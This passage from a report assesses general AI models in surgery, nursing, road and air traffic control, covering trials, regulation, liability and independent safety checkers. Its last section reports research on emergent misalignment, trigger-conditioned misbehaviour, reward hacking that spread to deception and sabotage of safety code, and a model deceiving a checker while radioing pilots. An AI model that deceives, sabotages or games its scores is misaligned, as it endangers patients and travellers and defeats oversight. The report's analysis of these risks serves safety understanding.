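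SRT-H succeeded on all eight gallbladders in the final test without human help. With only eight trials, a robot with a true success rate of 69% would have about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score. The gallbladders also came from dead pigs and lay outside the body, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. The robot still performed well when the team used red dye in place of blood, but dye only changes how the tissue looks.

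In the terms of the water-main example, SRT-H is a planner with a single body. Its developers trained both levels for this one operation, so its success doesn't show that a general model could do surgery.

### Live animals

*The surgeon's third hand* (2025), from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), reports an early test in a live animal, in which one AI system held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels. CUHK calls the method a general-purpose solution because engineers don't have to design a separate program for each task. Like Gato, the system did several tasks in turn with one body.

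In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), Yee, Oh and colleagues went further and let a learned policy cut living tissue with an electric current. They fixed small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits, a little over two hours in total. They then used the policy to control two robot arms operating on four other rabbits.

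The policy completed the removal in three of the four rabbits, in 34, 17 and 15 seconds of robot control. In the fourth, the left arm was in an awkward position when the surgeon handed over control, and a safety program stopped it before the policy could act. The surgeon finished by hand. All four survived the week of observation.

The surgeon had placed the instruments and indicated the phase of the operation to the policy with a key press. Yee and colleagues had built a network to recognise the phase from the video, but its output matched the surgeon's input only 24.6% of the time because the images from the new camera differed from those in its training. The result is closest to level 2. It also casts doubt on how much practice with dead tissue helps, because a version of the policy trained first on rabbit cadavers and another trained only on live rabbits both passed the same checks before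 deployment.

In July 2026, a team at the University of California San Diego published a study in *Nature* in which humanoid robots removed gallbladders from live pigs. These were the year's most widely reported animal operations, but they involved no surgical autonomy. Surgeons controlled every movement remotely from a console, as The Next Web notes in *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*. In one operation a humanoid worked with a human assistant, and in the other two humanoids worked side by side.

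Surgeons controlled the robots, so the study is evidence about what a humanoid body can do. A humanoid of about 27 kilograms, holding standard instruments with adapters, can reach and move well enough for this operation, while a specialised surgical robot weighs about 800 kilograms. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* reports that the team had to recalibrate the robots several times, which made the operations much longer than with specialised systems. Shanglei Liu, one of the surgeons, expects this to improve, and notes that the first robotic keyhole operation took six hours, while the same procedure now takes 30 minutes. A model could one day replace the surgeon at the controls, but it would need the skills that Kim's and Yee's teams had to train for separately.

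### Bleeding, soft tissue, force and emergencies

*Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that detects an injury, sucks away the blood hiding it, and then seals the wound with heat while a person supervises. The researchers tested it on spleens outside the body, pumping fluid through them to imitate bleeding. They explain that an earlier method for tracking blood in video assumed that only fluid and instruments move. In a living patient, breathing also moves the organs, so such software may mistake a moving organ for flowing blood.

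Soft tissue also changes shape when an instrument touches it, and cutting it changes how the rest stretches. Simulators imitate this poorly, so a surgical policy can't learn from simulated patients as easily as OmniAct learned from nearly a million simulated robots. Yee and colleagues compared designs in their simulator, then trained the final policy on real operations.

A surgeon operating by hand can feel tissue resist before it tears. The rabbit policy received no force data, since its inputs were the camera image and the position of each instrument. Surgeons at a console also lacked force feedback for years. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports that the newest da Vinci received European clearance for force feedback in September. Instruments that measure force could also record data from which a policy might learn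 how hard to pull.

Emergencies are difficult for a different reason, which is that recordings contain few of them. If a dangerous bleed happens once in 500 operations, recordings of 1,000 operations contain about two examples. Kim and colleagues could stage a missed grasp hundreds of times, but nobody can ethically stage a torn artery in a patient. Researchers can practise on animals and on organs with fluid pumped through them. A general model may also have been trained on thousands of written descriptions of such bleeds, but these explain what to do, not how the tissue moves when the clamp closes.

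### Where a nurse's time goes

In *How Is Registered Nursing Time Used?* (Ivziku, Vollero and colleagues, 2026), trained observers followed nurses through 177 complete shifts in five Italian teaching hospitals. They recorded 43,900 activities, about 250 per shift, which lasted just over two minutes on average. The shares below combine the study's main categories with its breakdown of each.

| Part of the shift | Share of recorded time | What it demands of a machine |
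|---|---|---|
| Giving medicines | 12% | Identifying the patient, checking the dose, making sure the patient takes it |
| Preparing medicines | 4% | Reading prescriptions, handling small containers |
| Checking vital signs | 8% | Placing sensors on a moving person, noticing when a reading doesn't fit how the patient looks |
| Talking with patients, including at admission and discharge | 6% | Conversation, judging what the patient has understood |
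| Washing and hygiene | 4% | Firm but gentle contact with the whole body |
| Other direct care | 14% | Many different skills, each needed for a small part of the shift |
| Records | 9% | Language, access to hospital software |
| Talking with colleagues, including handover | 9% | Language, judging what matters |
| Ward rounds and diet planning | 2% | Medical knowledge |
| Organising the ward | 10% | Delegating, training, administration |
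| Walking, waiting, interruptions and personal time | 21% | Moving through a busy building, switching between tasks |

The observers recorded overlapping activities separately and covered weekday mornings and afternoons, so nights may look different. *Nursing Workload and Optimal Staffing in Medical and Surgical Wards* finds that estimates of the time spent on direct care range from about 20% to 54%, largely because some researchers count only face-to-face contact. Ivziku and colleagues cite an American study of 767 nurses in which direct care took 19.3% of the time and documentation 35.3%.

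Keeping records and talking with colleagues make up about 18% of the Italian total, and a language model could help with both without a body. Most of the direct care requires touch. A table also lists separately activities that a nurse does at the same time. While washing a patient, a nurse may notice a sore on the patient's back or that the patient seems more confused than yesterday. A robot that only washes patients would save the nurse time but miss these signs, unless its designers also made it look for them.

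### Robots on the ward

Delivery is the most developed use of robots in nursing. Moxi, a one-armed wheeled robot from Diligent Robotics, has made more than a million deliveries in American hospitals. In 2025 the electronics manufacturer Foxconn began testing Nurabot, which carries medicines and samples, at a hospital in Taichung, Taiwan. Foxconn estimated that Nurabot could reduce nurses' workload by up to 30%. That seems high for a delivery robot, since *Potential of Assistive Robots in Clinical Nursing* cites a figure of 10.5% for the share of nursing time spent on transport, including taking patients to examinations. A robot that made every delivery would save less than 10.5%, because someone would still have to accompany many of the patients.

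Lifting and turning patients is at an earlier stage. In 2025 researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo demonstrated AIREC, a 150-kilogram humanoid prototype that rolled a cooperative volunteer onto his side, as carers do to change a patient or prevent bedsores. The force needed to turn an adult could also injure a frail patient, who might stiffen, grab the robot's arm or have a drip in the way.

In hands-on clinical care, researchers still often have a person control the robot. In *Humanoids in Hospitals*, Atar, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a system for operating a Unitree G1 humanoid remotely and used it to explore direct clinical tasks. As with the pig operations, the experiment tested whether the robot's body could do the work, with a person making the decisions.

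A million deliveries are therefore weak evidence that a robot can nurse. If Moxi drops a blood sample, a nurse can take another, but a robot that drops a patient can do permanent harm, and we can't estimate how often that would happen from a delivery record.

### Whether a machine can comfort a patient

One argument for machine comfort is that if a frightened patient becomes calmer, the comfort has worked, whatever produced it. Wendy Moyle's team in Australia tested this on 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes. Some got PARO, a robotic toy seal that responds to touch, some got the same seal with its electronics switched off, and the rest got their usual care. PARO improved pleasure more than usual care did. It was better than the switched-off seal only at holding people's attention, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having something soft to hold.

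A robot may have some advantages over a human nurse. It doesn't get impatient when a patient keeps asking the same question, and some patients may find it less embarrassing to be washed by a robot than by a stranger.

The opposing argument is that comfort is partly a relationship. A nurse who sits with a dying patient has chosen to be there and knows what fear is like, and for many people this is what comforts them. A robot could say the same words, but a patient who knows that no one means them may feel more alone. The disagreement is partly about values, so a better robot might not settle it.

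Trust is easier to examine because it can be right or wrong. Patients tell nurses things that affect their treatment, such as that they have stopped taking their pills, because they believe the nurse will use the information properly and can be held responsible. A robot's friendly voice can win the same trust before the robot has earned it. A hospital would have to measure whether patients believe the robot when it is right and question it when it is wrong, which a satisfaction survey doesn't do.

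### Approval for one use at a time

Regulators approve a medical device for a stated use. A robot that carries clean sheets is usually not a medical device, but the same robot becomes one if its maker sells it to lift patients or measure their blood pressure. A general model has no single stated use, so its maker would need evidence for each use.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New types of low- or moderate-risk device have a separate route, and the riskiest devices need full approval, usually with clinical trials. In the EU, an independent organisation called a notified body checks higher-risk devices against the maker's stated purpose. In both places, a change that could significantly affect safety generally needs a new review.

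This fits poorly with models that developers update every few months. *Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that existing rules were not designed for autonomous systems that keep adapting. In the United States, the maker can submit a predetermined change control plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The EU AI Act has a similar provision for changes planned at the first assessment. Such a plan might cover retraining a surgical policy on more appendix operations, but it wouldn't let the maker add gallbladder operations, because that would be a new use.

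Showing that serious errors are rare can take a great deal of evidence. If serious errors occur with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent operations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below one in 1,000, a maker needs about 3,000 operations without a serious error. A model with 20 uses would need 60,000 for every update. Regulators also accept laboratory tests and comparisons with existing devices, so they would seldom ask for so many patients, but the work still grows with the number of uses.

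Checking only how accurately a system predicts a surgeon's movements can make a more dangerous version look like an improvement. When Yee and colleagues let training change more of their network's image-processing layers, its average prediction error fell slightly, from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated episodes in which the robot strained dangerously against the entry hole rose from 6% to 69%.

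A separate adapter for each use could reduce the burden, because the maker could change the adapter for lifting patients without changing the one for giving medicines. But the hospital would then have to keep the old shared weights while the developer's other customers moved to newer ones.

### Who is liable when no licensed person acts

Today a machine usually acts on a patient only through a nurse or surgeon. In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that a professional fell below the standard of the profession. A model has no professional licence and no money to pay damages, so if it acts alone, the patient has to bring the claim against the hospital that chose it or the companies that made it.

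American federal law blocks many state-law claims against the makers of devices that went through full approval, though it generally leaves more room for claims over devices the FDA cleared as equivalent to older ones. In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software in products sold after 9 December 2026. Injured patients must prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can presume some of the required facts when the technology makes proving them excessively difficult. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include the developer of a model inside another company's robot.

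The case of the fourth rabbit shows how hard it can be to assign blame. The arm started in a bad position, the safety program stopped it, and the policy never moved it. If a patient had bled during the delay, the surgeon, the hospital, the maker of the arm and the developer of the safety program could each have blamed another. Logs of who controlled the arm at each moment would help a court, and Yee and colleagues kept such logs.

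### What a general model adds, and what it lacks

The strongest argument for using one general system in a hospital is that the work is so varied. Michael Yip, an engineer on the pig operations, argues in UC San Diego's *The robot will see you now* that hospitals can't justify buying a special robot for every new task. A humanoid that assists at an operation could also fetch instruments and clean the room afterwards. The argument is stronger for nursing, because no single task fills much of the shift. A general model can also take spoken instructions from staff and explain to a patient what it is about to do.

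In the most direct surgical comparison, a specialised policy outperformed a general model. Yee and colleagues trained both on the same recordings from rabbit cadavers. The general model was GR00T-H, which is designed for medical robots and was released with the *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) dataset. In simulation, the specialised policy reached the appendix and closed its jaws on the tissue without a safety violation in 13 of 16 episodes, while GR00T-H never did. However, the simulator supplied the current phase of the task to the specialised policy but not to GR00T-H. When a network estimated the phase instead, the specialised policy succeeded in only four or six of the 16 episodes, depending on how the network had been trained.

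General policies may do better if something else keeps track of the procedure. *SurgeCount* (2026) uses π0, a general robot policy, to count surgical sponges, because a sponge left inside a patient can cause serious harm. The robot must separate three overlapping sponges and put them one at a time into numbered slots. A human-written protocol sets the order of the steps, which prevents the policy from switching back and forth between them.

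A hospital could use a general planner to choose among specialised policies, each approved separately. The planner would replace the surgeon's key presses in the rabbit operations. It would also need approval, because even a perfect cut can kill a patient if it is made in the wrong phase of the operation. Before using the planner on patients, developers could test it on recordings of past operations by comparing its choice of phase with the surgeon's at every moment.

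## Traffic control on the roads and in the air

A surgical robot works on one patient at a time, while a traffic controller's decisions affect everyone using a junction or a stretch of sky. The job doesn't require a body, because drivers and pilots move the vehicles, but Shanghai has tried using humanoid robots for it. 新华社's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026) describes two that stood at junctions near a conference, watched the traffic lights and made the matching police hand signals, while the lights still controlled who could go.

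The decisions also interact. A longer green light on one road makes traffic on another wait longer, and the cars it lets through soon reach the next junction. In the air, turning one aircraft away from a second can put it in the path of a third.

### How signals respond to queues

Signal control is a loop in which a program measures the queues or the delay, chooses the next phase (a set of movements that get a green light together) and measures again. For one road into the junction, the queue after a full cycle of the lights is

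q′ = max(0, q + a − s·g)

Here q is the number of cars queued at the start of the cycle, a is the number that arrive during it, g is the seconds of green, and s is the number of cars that can pass per second of green, typically about 0.5. If 15 cars arrive in each 90-second cycle, 30 seconds of green is enough. If 20 arrive, five are left over each cycle, and after 15 minutes the queue is 50 cars, or about 350 metres, which may block the junction behind.

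There are four main ways to choose the timing:

| Method | How it sets the lights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | Follows a stored timetable for the time of day | Can't react to unexpected traffic |
| Actuated and adaptive control | Extends a green while cars keep coming, or recalculates timings from measured traffic | Depends on detectors and on rules that engineers have to tune |
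| Reinforcement learning | Practises in a simulator and learns the choices that reduce delay | May meet traffic unlike the simulator's |
| Language model | Reads a description of the queues and writes a decision, often with reasons | Slow, and its stated reasons may not be what produced the decision |

Fixed timing remains the most common method of signal control because it is cheap and reliable, according to *Chat2SPaT* (2025). That paper uses a language model only to turn an engineer's typed description into a signal plan. *DGLight* (2026) uses one to control the signals directly. It trains a version of Llama with 8 billion weights to give a reason with each decision, since cities hesitate to adopt controllers they can't explain. It also notes that real-time control usually needs a small model.

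### Results in simulation and on real streets

| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, one junction | Fixed timing | 46.3% less delay |
| Same simulation | Actuated control | 34.4% less delay |
| Simulation, another junction | Optimised actuated control | 11–32% less delay, depending on the movement |
| Beijing, 13 junctions | Before AI control | Speed up about 21%, congestion index down about 19% |
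| Shanghai, 20 junctions around a hospital | Before AI control | Speed up 13.2%, with 14.9% more traffic |

The first two results come from *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) and the third from *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026). Part of the 46.3% is due to a weak baseline, because the same figures imply that ordinary actuated control had already cut delay by about 18%. Simulating a single junction also can't show whether the controller causes congestion at neighbouring ones.

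The Beijing system is closer to a general model. 北京日报's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports that a large model analyses traffic and can generate about 200 signal plans in 50 seconds, and that the system adds 1 to 15 seconds of green when a junction is congested. Fifty seconds is too slow for catching a cup but acceptable for a queue that builds up over several minutes. A 21% rise in speed shortens a journey by about 17%, but this isn't directly comparable with a percentage cut in delay, which covers only time lost to waiting. Both cities' figures are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may account for some of the gain.

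Shanghai has the larger installation. In July 2026 it covered more than 1,200 junctions, and average speed had risen by 4.1% at single junctions. By December it covered more than 1,800 junctions and the rise was 11.9%, according to 解放日报's *上海公安通过科技赋能精细分配通行资源* (2026). If the rise at the original junctions had stayed at 4.1%, speeds at the 600 new ones would have had to rise by about 27%, so either the older junctions improved a great deal or the measurement method changed.

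One case from Shanghai shows why junctions need to share information. Cars turning left out of Zhengtong Road met a red light at the next junction, filled the short road between the two, and blocked the junction they had just left. The system traced the problem to poorly coordinated lights and a narrow cycle lane. Traffic police then set the downstream lights to start clearing their queue 12 seconds before more cars arrived, which raised the short road's capacity by 84.4%. The city also widened the cycle lane and added a red light for cars turning right. Warnings of conflicts between cars and bicycles in the evening peak fell from over 300 a day to over 20, partly because of the wider cycle lane.

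In the water-main example's terms, this is a planner with a shared view of many sites. But it can't remove every cause of a queue, such as the full car park that started the jam around the Shanghai hospital.

### What an air traffic controller does

An air traffic controller's first task is to keep aircraft separated. In the airspace between airports, British trainees learn to keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two airliners flying towards each other, each at 450 knots, close a gap of 5 nautical miles in 20 seconds, so a controller has to act well before they are close.

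Sequencing means putting arriving aircraft in order. A light aircraft needs about 6 miles behind a heavy one because of the turbulent air the heavy one leaves. A heavy aircraft needs 4 miles behind another heavy one, and the other pairs in this example need 3. If three heavy and three light aircraft land alternately, starting with a heavy one, the line is 24 miles long. If the light ones land first, the line is 17 miles, and at 140 knots the last aircraft lands three minutes sooner.

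The controller gives these instructions by radio and checks that the pilot repeats them correctly. In an emergency such as a loss of cabin pressure, a pilot may have to descend immediately through altitudes that other aircraft are using, and the controller has to direct them out of the way.

### Project Bluebird

Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS (the main British air traffic service), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. It has built a detailed simulation, known as a digital twin, of the airspace that London's area control centre manages. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) used this simulation to give AI agents a version of the practical exam that NATS trainees take after their first course, which lasts five months.

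Each agent controlled traffic in three half-hour exercises that it had not seen before. Instructors graded the agents as they would students, but the agents sent commands directly to the simulator instead of using the radio.

| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Controlling | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Planning | Fail | Fail | Pass |
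| Coordination with neighbouring sectors | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The designers built both agents for this job, and neither is a general model. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with controllers, and Falcon searches for efficient routes by repeatedly altering and testing them.

Hawk failed on safety in the second round, although it never let two aircraft get too close. The assessors found one unsafe instruction and six occasions when it had not ensured separation. Trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, for example by stopping a climb 1,000 feet below crossing traffic until that traffic has passed. With Hawk's instructions, a slow reply from a pilot or a change in the wind could have brought aircraft too close together.

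Bluebird's partners planned a further experiment for 2026 in which, according to Aerospace America, an agent would receive live information about real aircraft. NATS has started using the simulator to recruit human controllers.

### Language models as controllers

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general language models as controllers, giving them the pilot's side of the conversation from a real sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay. Another model scored their replies. The nine models averaged about 4.1 out of 5 for using the aircraft's call sign properly and for brevity, but only 2.1 for giving the right instruction. A human expert who reviewed 180 of the replies rated them about a point higher, but also gave correctness the lowest scores.

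A controller who sounds fluent but gives wrong answers is particularly dangerous, because pilots may take fluency as a sign of competence. The models also tended to repeat their own mistakes. Under the longest and strictest set of instructions, they started answering "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction, and each "Roger" in the context made the next more likely. In one conversation, a model failed to hand the aircraft over to the next airport's controller, but did so correctly once the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's.

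The test was partly unfair because the models had no radar picture or live weather, so some of the facts in their replies had to be guesses. The best performer, GPT-5.4, is also older than the GPT-6 models that now control robots. The median reply took less than two seconds, so speed was not the problem. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that current language models should not take part in live control but could draft routine messages or help train controllers.

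Further training may help. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026), language models steered simulated small drones away from one another. Without further training, the models were not good enough in crowded airspace. Training them on decisions labelled by people reduced near-collisions, including those with drones that followed fixed rules.

### What is in operation

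AI already changes some traffic lights in Beijing and Shanghai. In air traffic control, Carvell and colleagues write that no system in operation makes a controller's decisions. Existing tools predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts, but the controller decides how to resolve them. Europe's most advanced candidate, Eurocontrol's ARGOS, was still a prototype in January 2026 and uses hand-designed rules.

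The largest recent project is SMART, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched over Washington in September 2026. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, schedules and airport capacity, to predict congestion and suggest routes and departure times. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the system as a planning layer, with controllers still responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart.

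By November the FAA had extended the $875 million system to all 22 American centres that handle traffic between airports, although lawmakers had asked for a pause in the Washington area, according to Pope's *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers* (2026). FAA specialists check each suggestion, and local controllers can refuse it. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) reports early results of 180 rerouted flights, with an average saving of ten minutes each. SMART covered only part of the country for most of that time, but fewer than four rerouted flights a day is still a tiny share of the roughly 45,000 that American controllers handle.

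### Why a general model is hard to certify

Traffic software has to be predictable because other people plan around it. A driver expects a yellow light before a red one, and a controller in the next sector expects an aircraft to arrive at the agreed height. After an accident, investigators also need to reproduce what the software did.

Regulators therefore ask for evidence of how software was built as well as how it performs. The standard for ground-based air traffic software, DO-278A in the United States and ED-109A in Europe, requires developers to write down what the software must do, link each requirement to the code and to tests, and control every later change. At the stricter levels, the tests must run every statement in the program. EU rules adopted in 2023 also require a certificate from the EU's aviation safety agency for equipment that controllers use to keep aircraft apart.

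A neural network fits this process badly. It performs much the same multiplications whatever its input, so one test can run nearly all of its code but show almost nothing about its behaviour. No single weight corresponds to "keep aircraft 5 miles apart". An engineer can make a model give the same answer to the same input every time, but a slightly different radar picture may produce a very different answer. An update to the weights can change any behaviour, including behaviour that passed the last set of tests.

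Testing alone can't provide the missing evidence of safety, just as it can't for rare surgical errors. A European safety requirement from 2001 allowed air traffic management to contribute directly to at most 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would take about 190 million flight hours without such an accident.

### A fixed rule for the traffic lights

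Another approach is to have a small, separate program check each proposal the general model makes. The program can be simple enough for engineers to prove that it works.

Suppose the general model controls the junction outside the hospital after the water main bursts. It proposes a 90-second cycle with green for north–south traffic from second 0 to second 50, and for east–west traffic from second 48 to second 80. The checking program has a table C, in which Cᵢⱼ is 1 if movements i and j cross and 0 if they don't. For every pair of movements and every moment t, it requires

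gᵢ(t) · gⱼ(t) · Cᵢⱼ = 0

where g is 1 when a movement has a green light and 0 when it doesn't. At second 49 all three numbers are 1, so the program rejects the plan and the junction continues with its stored timetable. The model tries again with north–south green ending at second 43, and the plan passes.

| Error in the proposed plan | Does the rule catch it? |
|---|---|
| Two crossing roads have green together | Yes |
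| East–west turns green one second after north–south ends, with cars still in the junction | Only if the rule also sets a minimum gap |
| Pedestrians get four seconds to cross a wide road | Only if the rule also sets a minimum crossing time |
| A busy road gets five seconds of green and its queue keeps growing | No |
| A dirty camera makes a full road look empty | No |
| Cars get a green light into the flooded street, or towards a stalled robotaxi | No |
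| The ambulance comes from the east and the model clears the road from the north | No |
| Two junctions have safe plans that together block the road between them | No |
| An engineer left a new cycle crossing out of table C | No |

The errors it misses are mostly mistakes about the world outside the plan. Some could still kill someone, such as a patient in the delayed ambulance.

Engineers can check the rule completely. A standard American junction has eight main vehicle movements, so there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations of green lights. Only 17 are safe (all red, eight single movements and eight pairs), and a computer can test all 256 in an instant. The proof holds for any plan from any model, so the city can update the model without repeating the tests. The rule depends only on the lights, so it works the same way if the model is also running a hospital ward. If work on the ward delays the model's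 next plan, the stored timetable takes over.

American signal cabinets already contain a device based on this principle. It monitors the electricity going to the lamps, and if conflicting greens last for about half a second, it switches all the junction's signals to flashing. This catches faults in the wiring as well as in the signal plan.

### The same design in the air

A junction can stop all traffic when something goes wrong, but an aircraft can't stop. The checking program should therefore accept an instruction only if every pair of aircraft would stay 5 miles or 1,000 feet apart even if no other instruction followed. If the model then failed or lost its connection, a human controller would have time to take over. Hawk did not hold its own instructions to this standard, and a program that checked only the current distances would have approved everything it did in its second exam.

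The check requires predicting where each aircraft will be, which makes it much larger than the rule for the lights. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an agent called Mallard that simulates each possible instruction before giving it, allowing for uncertainty about the aircraft's speed. Mallard has aircraft follow predefined routes, so it chooses from a list instead of considering every possible path. It also plans for all the aircraft in a sector together. The planner in *Solution space path planning* (2026), tested on simulated traffic over the Netherlands, plans for one aircraft at a time, so there may be no safe path left for an aircraft late in the order.

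Such a check depends on accurate predictions. When Bluebird's team compared their simulator with the one at the NATS college, the average horizontal error was about a quarter of a mile or less. But in one of the three exercises, about 8% of aircraft were outside the accepted limits of 2.5 miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically. If the predictions for two aircraft were each wrong by 2.5 miles in the worst direction, a predicted gap of 5 miles could be no gap. The program would have to require wider gaps, so a sector could handle fewer aircraft.

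Radio messages to pilots need a safeguard too. If a language model wrote them itself, it could propose a safe height to the checking program and tell the pilot a different one. In a safer design, the model would choose an aircraft, a height and a heading, and a simple program would turn the approved choice into speech. Even then, the model could leave an aircraft that was short of fuel waiting behind three others without breaking any separation rule.

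## Keeping behaviour learned in one role out of another

A checking program can stop a model from steering two aircraft into each other, but no rule that simple can detect a lie to a patient. In most of a nurse's work, safety depends on how the model tends to behave. That is harder to ensure if the same weights also run game characters, because a model playing a villain well has to deceive and kill within the game, and the same model mustn't hide even a missed dose when it works as a nurse.

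In principle, a game villain and a nurse can share the same values. An actor can play a murderer and be kind to the stage crew afterwards. A villain can lie to the player about where the treasure is, but it shouldn't lie about whether the game has charged the player's bank card. But a network learns from examples and scores, so it may learn the villain's behaviour without learning where that behaviour has to stop. This can happen even if the villain and the nurse are unconnected instances, because they share the weights that training changed.

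### How a model gets its role

The easiest way to give a model a role is to describe it in the instructions at the start of a session. In Zhu's notation, this changes the policy's inputs but not the policy π, so the nurse robot still has all the villain's skills. Only text separates the two roles, and other people can add text that weakens the separation. For example, a visitor might tell the robot that everyone on the ward is rehearsing a play.

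Fine-tuning changes π itself. If a developer trains the villain and the nurse separately from one base model, nothing the villain learns afterwards can affect the nurse. But if the developer trains the villain first and then turns it into a nurse, the nurse may keep some of the villain's behaviour, since further training often makes a behaviour rarer without removing it. Adapters keep each role's changes in a separate set of weights, as on the servers that run many robots from one model.

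| Method | What differs between nurse and villain | How the villain's behaviour could still reach the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text in the context | Misleading text, or a model that misjudges its situation |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights | The server attaches the wrong adapter, or the behaviour is in the shared weights |
| Separate fine-tuning | Potentially all the weights | The model learned the behaviour before the variants split |
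| Separate training from the start | The weights and possibly the data | Both models learned it from similar data |

Even careful training can teach an agent the wrong lesson. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied agents that learned one or more tasks in sequence, using over 100 training sequences and over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that the most noticeable features of a task drive what an agent does in an unfamiliar environment. A nurse robot might therefore learn to be gentle with people in hospital gowns rather than with patients.

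### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on one narrow task can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. Betley and colleagues named this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without mentioning them. The resulting model sometimes praised tyrants or wrote that AIs should enslave humans, although none of the examples concerned such subjects. It gave harmful answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team selected, while the original GPT-4o never did.

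In one variation on the experiment, the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the broad effect disappeared, which suggests that the model had learned from the apparent dishonesty rather than from the flaws. In another variation, the examples contained flawed code only when the request included a particular phrase. That model gave harmful answers about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it wasn't. A network can therefore learn to confine bad behaviour to one context, but a hospital could test such a model thousands of times without finding the problem.

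Small adapters can also cause broad misbehaviour. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, and a rank-1 adapter was enough. The damage stays in the variant that uses the adapter, so a faulty nursing adapter wouldn't affect the traffic controller, but it could affect nursing well beyond the task it was made for.

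Cheating learned in one task can also spread to other behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well, which may include tricks the developers didn't intend. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives examples from current models, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also started to deceive and to cooperate with malicious users. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* points out that nobody had trained or instructed the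 model to do these things.

Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made this model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked on tasks as an agent. Similarly, a nurse robot could answer every question about patient safety correctly and still take shortcuts in its physical work.

A newer experiment supports the link between cheating and more serious misconduct. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat and put it in a simulated test that it could pass only by attacking another company's systems. The variant attacked in 38% of runs, and none of the eight production models tested did.

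### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A model for many jobs needs training on many kinds of task. It can still learn bad habits from varied training, because some strategies work in nearly every job, such as working out what the scorer measures and producing that. Variety may discourage tricks that work in one job, since they usually fail in the next.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

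Training one model on many jobs can strengthen reward-seeking more than the habits suited to each job. As an invented example, suppose a model can succeed at each job either through a habit suited to that job or by seeking reward, and each habit starts out 1,000 times as strong as reward-seeking. A strategy doubles in strength with every 1,000 episodes in which it succeeds. After 12,000 episodes of one job, both strategies have doubled 12 times, so the habit keeps its lead. If the developer spreads the same 12,000 episodes evenly over 12 jobs, each habit doubles only once, but reward-seeking succeeds in every job and still doubles 12 times. It is then 4,096 times as strong as it was at the start, and about twice as strong as any of the habits.

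*Physics of RL* reached a similar hypothesis earlier with a toy model. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its initial frequency multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

Each of our four roles would have its own imperfect score, and a model that had learned to seek reward could exploit all of them. A nurse robot might be scored on complete charts, a traffic controller on short queues at the detectors, and a game character on keeping people playing. The same reward-seeking could lead the model to fill in a chart without checking the patient, hold cars back where there are no detectors, and pester a child to continue the game.

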